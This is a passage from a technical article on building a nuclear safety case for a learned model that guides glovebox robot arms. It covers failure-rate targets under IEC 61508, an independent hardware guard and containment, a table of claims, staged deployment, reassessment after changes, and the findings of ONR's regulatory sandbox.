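If the guard fails only through hardware faults, the breach rate levels off at 20 times the target as demands increase, because a broken guard causes one accident and is then repaired. A design weakness makes the breach rate keep rising in proportion to the number of demands. At 1,000 demands a year, a guard with such a weakness could fail on no more than one demand in 10 million to meet the target, far below one in 10,000, the lowest failure rate ONR accepts for a single computer-based system. This is a strong reason to keep software out of the guard.

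Under IEC 61508-1, the supplier of a control system not designated as safety-related cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 0.09 a year. The supplier must also support the claim with operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or industry data on generic equipment. A claim of 0.1 demands a year is just within the limit, but claiming a much lower rate would make the model a safety-related system, and the 2010 edition has no specific rules on trained parameters for such systems. Anyone who relies on the limit should check its wording in the edition that the contract specifies.

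Operating experience looks like the only permitted kind of support that is realistic for a large network. Supporting a claim of at most 0.1 demands a year at 95% confidence takes 2.9957 / 0.1 ≈ 30 years of operation without a demand, or three years with ten gloveboxes.

Strengthening the containment is a better way to relax the guard's target. If the containment survived 99 of every 100 impacts, the guard could fail 100 times as often, at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. Engineers can support the 99% figure with impact tests, provided that whatever disables the guard does not also make the impact harder.

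### The argument for the glovebox

The safety case can now assign each claim to a part that can support it. The version below covers the mode in which a person guides the arms and the model resists movements towards the wall.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest step | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The designers have found the important hazards | Hazard analysis for every tool and every step of the task | Imagining what a learned model might do | A credible route to a leak that is not on the list |
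| 2. The guard stops the arm whatever the model commands | Circuit analysis; stopping tests at full motor speed | Choosing the worst combination of speed and load | One combination that reaches the wall |
| 3. No fault can mislead both the model and the guard | Separate sensors, wiring and power; deliberate faults in tests | Finding connections that nobody drew | One shared part, such as a power supply |
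| 4. Stopping the arm is safe at every step | Power cuts during trials of the whole task | Rare steps, such as changing a tool | One step at which a stopped arm causes harm |
| 5. The containment survives most impacts | Force calculations; impact and puncture tests | Ageing of seals and windows | A failed test on an aged sample |
| 6. The computer runs the approved model as written | IEC 61508-3 evidence; comparison of outputs; file hashes | Closed libraries | A different file in the plant |
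| 7. The model makes the work safer than the alternatives would | Trials against hand processing and a conventional distance alarm | Little experience of either | An alarm that does as well |
| 8. The other claims will remain true | Change control; trip records; repeat tests | Slow changes that nobody records | A change that bypassed review |

Only claim 7 depends directly on the model behaving well. Data records, proofs and tests on the trained parameters belong under that claim, and if they are wrong, the glovebox becomes less useful but should not leak. The certificate for the inference code belongs under claim 6, which does not help to stop the arm. If the operator relies on a low demand rate to justify a cheaper guard, that rate becomes a ninth claim, and a model failure can then invalidate the safety argument.

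Claim 1 is the most worrying. Adelard expects the opacity of a trained model to undermine any claim that the designers have identified every hazard, and ONR notes that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point. One practical method is to ask, for each output, what would happen if it were absent, late, too strong, reversed or unsteady, as engineers already do for conventional plant. This would have revealed the force that shakes a container loose. The method works here because the model has only one output, but for a robot that plans its own sequence of actions, the list of possible errors has no obvious end.

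The safety case depends on claims 1 to 4 all being true. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, and the doubts are unrelated, confidence in all four is only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%. The containment still protects people if claim 2 or claim 3 is wrong, but it does not help much if the designers have missed a hazard that involves no impact.

The operator can challenge the argument by giving the table to someone who did not write it and asking for evidence that would fill the last column. An independent engineer might find in an afternoon that one power supply feeds both the camera and the guard. The safety case should record each doubt, including those that remain, with what the team did about it and who accepted the answer.

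### From advice to supervised control

The operator can expand the model's role in stages. The sandbox group recommended phased deployment, starting with advice and with uses that have no safety significance. In the glovebox, the model could first run without any connection to the controls. It could then display a warning while technicians practise with harmless material, and next push back with a limited force, still on harmless material. The glovebox would process radioactive material only after these stages. Autonomous operation would come last and need the stronger containment. The route map recommends developing and testing assurance methods on systems with limited control before moving to fully autonomous ones.

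The guard should be working from the first practical session, because advice can also cause accidents. Technicians who have seen 200 correct warnings may treat the absence of a warning as proof that the way is clear. Adelard warns that people who learn to trust a system on easy cases can wrongly trust it on hard ones.

Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, agreed before the trial. The operator might require evidence that the model's errors place fewer than ten demands a year on the guard. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 110 days of operation on one glovebox without such a demand, which is practical. The result would show that the model can be used without excessive wear on the guard, and it would not weaken the SIL 3 target.

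ONR suggests strict controls at first, some of which the operator can relax as experience grows, and advises designing the plant to allow this. That is reasonable for extra supervision or low speed limits, but it does not justify removing the guard. Thirty glovebox-years without a demand support a rate of only 0.1 demands a year, so without the guard the arm could still hit the wall 1,000 times as often as the operator can tolerate.

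Experience also carries over less well to a stage where the model has more authority. A person can ignore advice, but a force on the controls changes where the arm goes. ONR accepts that the transfer of learning may be limited where decisions depend more on AI than in earlier applications.

### What to redo after a change

Even good claims will need reassessing, because the model, the plant and the work will all change. ONR recommends a proportionate assessment of what each change could affect, and does not expect complete revalidation every time. The table applies this to the glovebox.

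| Change | What to redo | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All behavioural tests of the model; the count of demands on the guard; a review of hazards for new kinds of error | Guard and containment evidence, if it assumes nothing about the model |
| Different data in service, such as new lamps or worn tools | Checks on the operating domain; tests under the new conditions | Code evidence; the guard, if its own sensors are unaffected |
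| New camera or processor | Comparison of outputs; timing; tests with images from the new camera | Containment evidence |
| Stronger motors or a heavier tool | Worst-force calculation; guard stopping tests; safe-state checks; tests of the model on the new movements | Most of the code evidence |
| New task or material | The whole argument, starting with the hazards | Test methods; some component evidence |

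A team focused on AI may approve the new motors quickly because the model file has not changed, even though they let the arm hit the wall harder than the containment was built to withstand.

Retraining can change the model's output for any input, so there is little scope to make reassessment of the trained parameters proportionate to the change. Separating the model from the guard therefore helps with maintenance as well as safety, because the supplier can retrain the model without reopening claims 2 to 5. If the guard's design relied on a rate of 0.1 demands a year, every update would put that figure in doubt.

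Motors age and cameras drift gradually, so the operator should regularly repeat a fixed set of approaches, for example every month, and compare the results with those from commissioning. A rise in guard trips is also a useful warning, provided someone reviews each trip instead of just resetting the arm.

### Signs of a weak case

An assessor who has only a day with the documents can look for these signs:

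- The supplier offers a certificate for the inference engine, or a SIL rating for the processor, as evidence about the trained model.
- The guard's target depends on a low demand rate, and the case gives no source for that rate.
- The guard uses the same camera, joint sensors, processor or power supply as the model.
- The safety calculation uses the model's confidence score as its probability of being right.
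- The case relies on an operator to prevent an impact that takes less time than a person needs to react.
- Engineers tested the guard at the arm's normal speed, not at the highest speed the motors can reach.
- The operating hours come from a different task, or from earlier versions of the model.
- Every claim has supporting evidence, but the document states no result that would have led the team to reject the design.

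The last sign is the most general. A team that can't describe a failed test probably chose its tests after seeing the results.

### ONR's later sandbox and the route map

ONR's second sandbox, completed in March 2026, shows how operators are applying this approach to simpler problems. Each model has fixed parameters and performs a single task.

For weld radiographs, one model would separate clear films from those with defects, and another would sort the defects into acceptable and actionable. A radiographer would review every film flagged as having an actionable defect, but only a sample of the cleared films. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects, at 95% confidence. If 20 of 1,000 welds have such defects and the models miss two, a radiographer who samples a tenth of the cleared films has only a 10% chance of seeing each missed defect. Sampling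 can therefore reveal that the models have got worse, but it is unlikely to catch a missed defect in an individual weld. ONR also records that the developers trained and tested the models without any normal images, so those tests cannot measure how often the models would reject a sound weld.

One of the waste applications estimates how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops, and advises the operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary objective is to judge at least two drops in every three correctly. If each judgement were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the model would meet this objective in about 90% of sets of three. The errors probably aren't independent, because the drops come from the same sludge and are filmed by the same camera, but a qualified person makes the final decision.

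The other waste application picks out particular items for sorting, and detects about 80% of them. The current manual process sends no items to the wrong category, and the operators want to keep it that way. A conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. As ONR describes it, this check would catch a wrong identification but not necessarily a missed item, so an assessor should ask where unidentified items go. If they go to the more secure category by default, a missed item takes up secure storage space unnecessarily. If they go to the less secure one, a missed item is the more serious error, and the detector may not catch it.

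ONR now sees signs that, in some applications, a suitable architecture may allow an adequate demonstration of safety. When ONR (2026) announced the findings in May, it went further and said the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely" within the existing framework. The full report's conclusion was conditional on the detailed design, so an operator should not cite the announcement as approval.

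The route map arranges future work by how well the rest of the plant can limit a failure. It starts with AI that poses minimal safety risk, such as maintenance predictions, and continues with safety-related AI that guards can contain. The third group is systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures have tolerable consequences, and the last is tightly constrained safety-critical systems. The glovebox with a good guard belongs in the second group, as long as its undetected errors cannot cause a serious leak.

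Adelard gives overlapping timescales: one to two years to identify the gaps, one to five for the first AI systems in low-integrity uses, and three to ten for more complex ones. It considers the nuclear industry still early in the first phase. It also suggests that ONR consider replacing production excellence and independent confidence-building measures with more detailed claims and evidence about particular properties. That would suit a learned model, because the assessor could ask directly what supports each claim instead of arguing about what production excellence and confidence-building are each supposed to prove.

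These are consultants' proposals, which ONR has not adopted as policy. The consultants' eleven research priorities include the limits of testing AI and the requirements for safety monitors in autonomous systems. Justifying a relay that stops an arm near a wall does not require that research, but justifying a monitor for a robot that plans its own work probably does.
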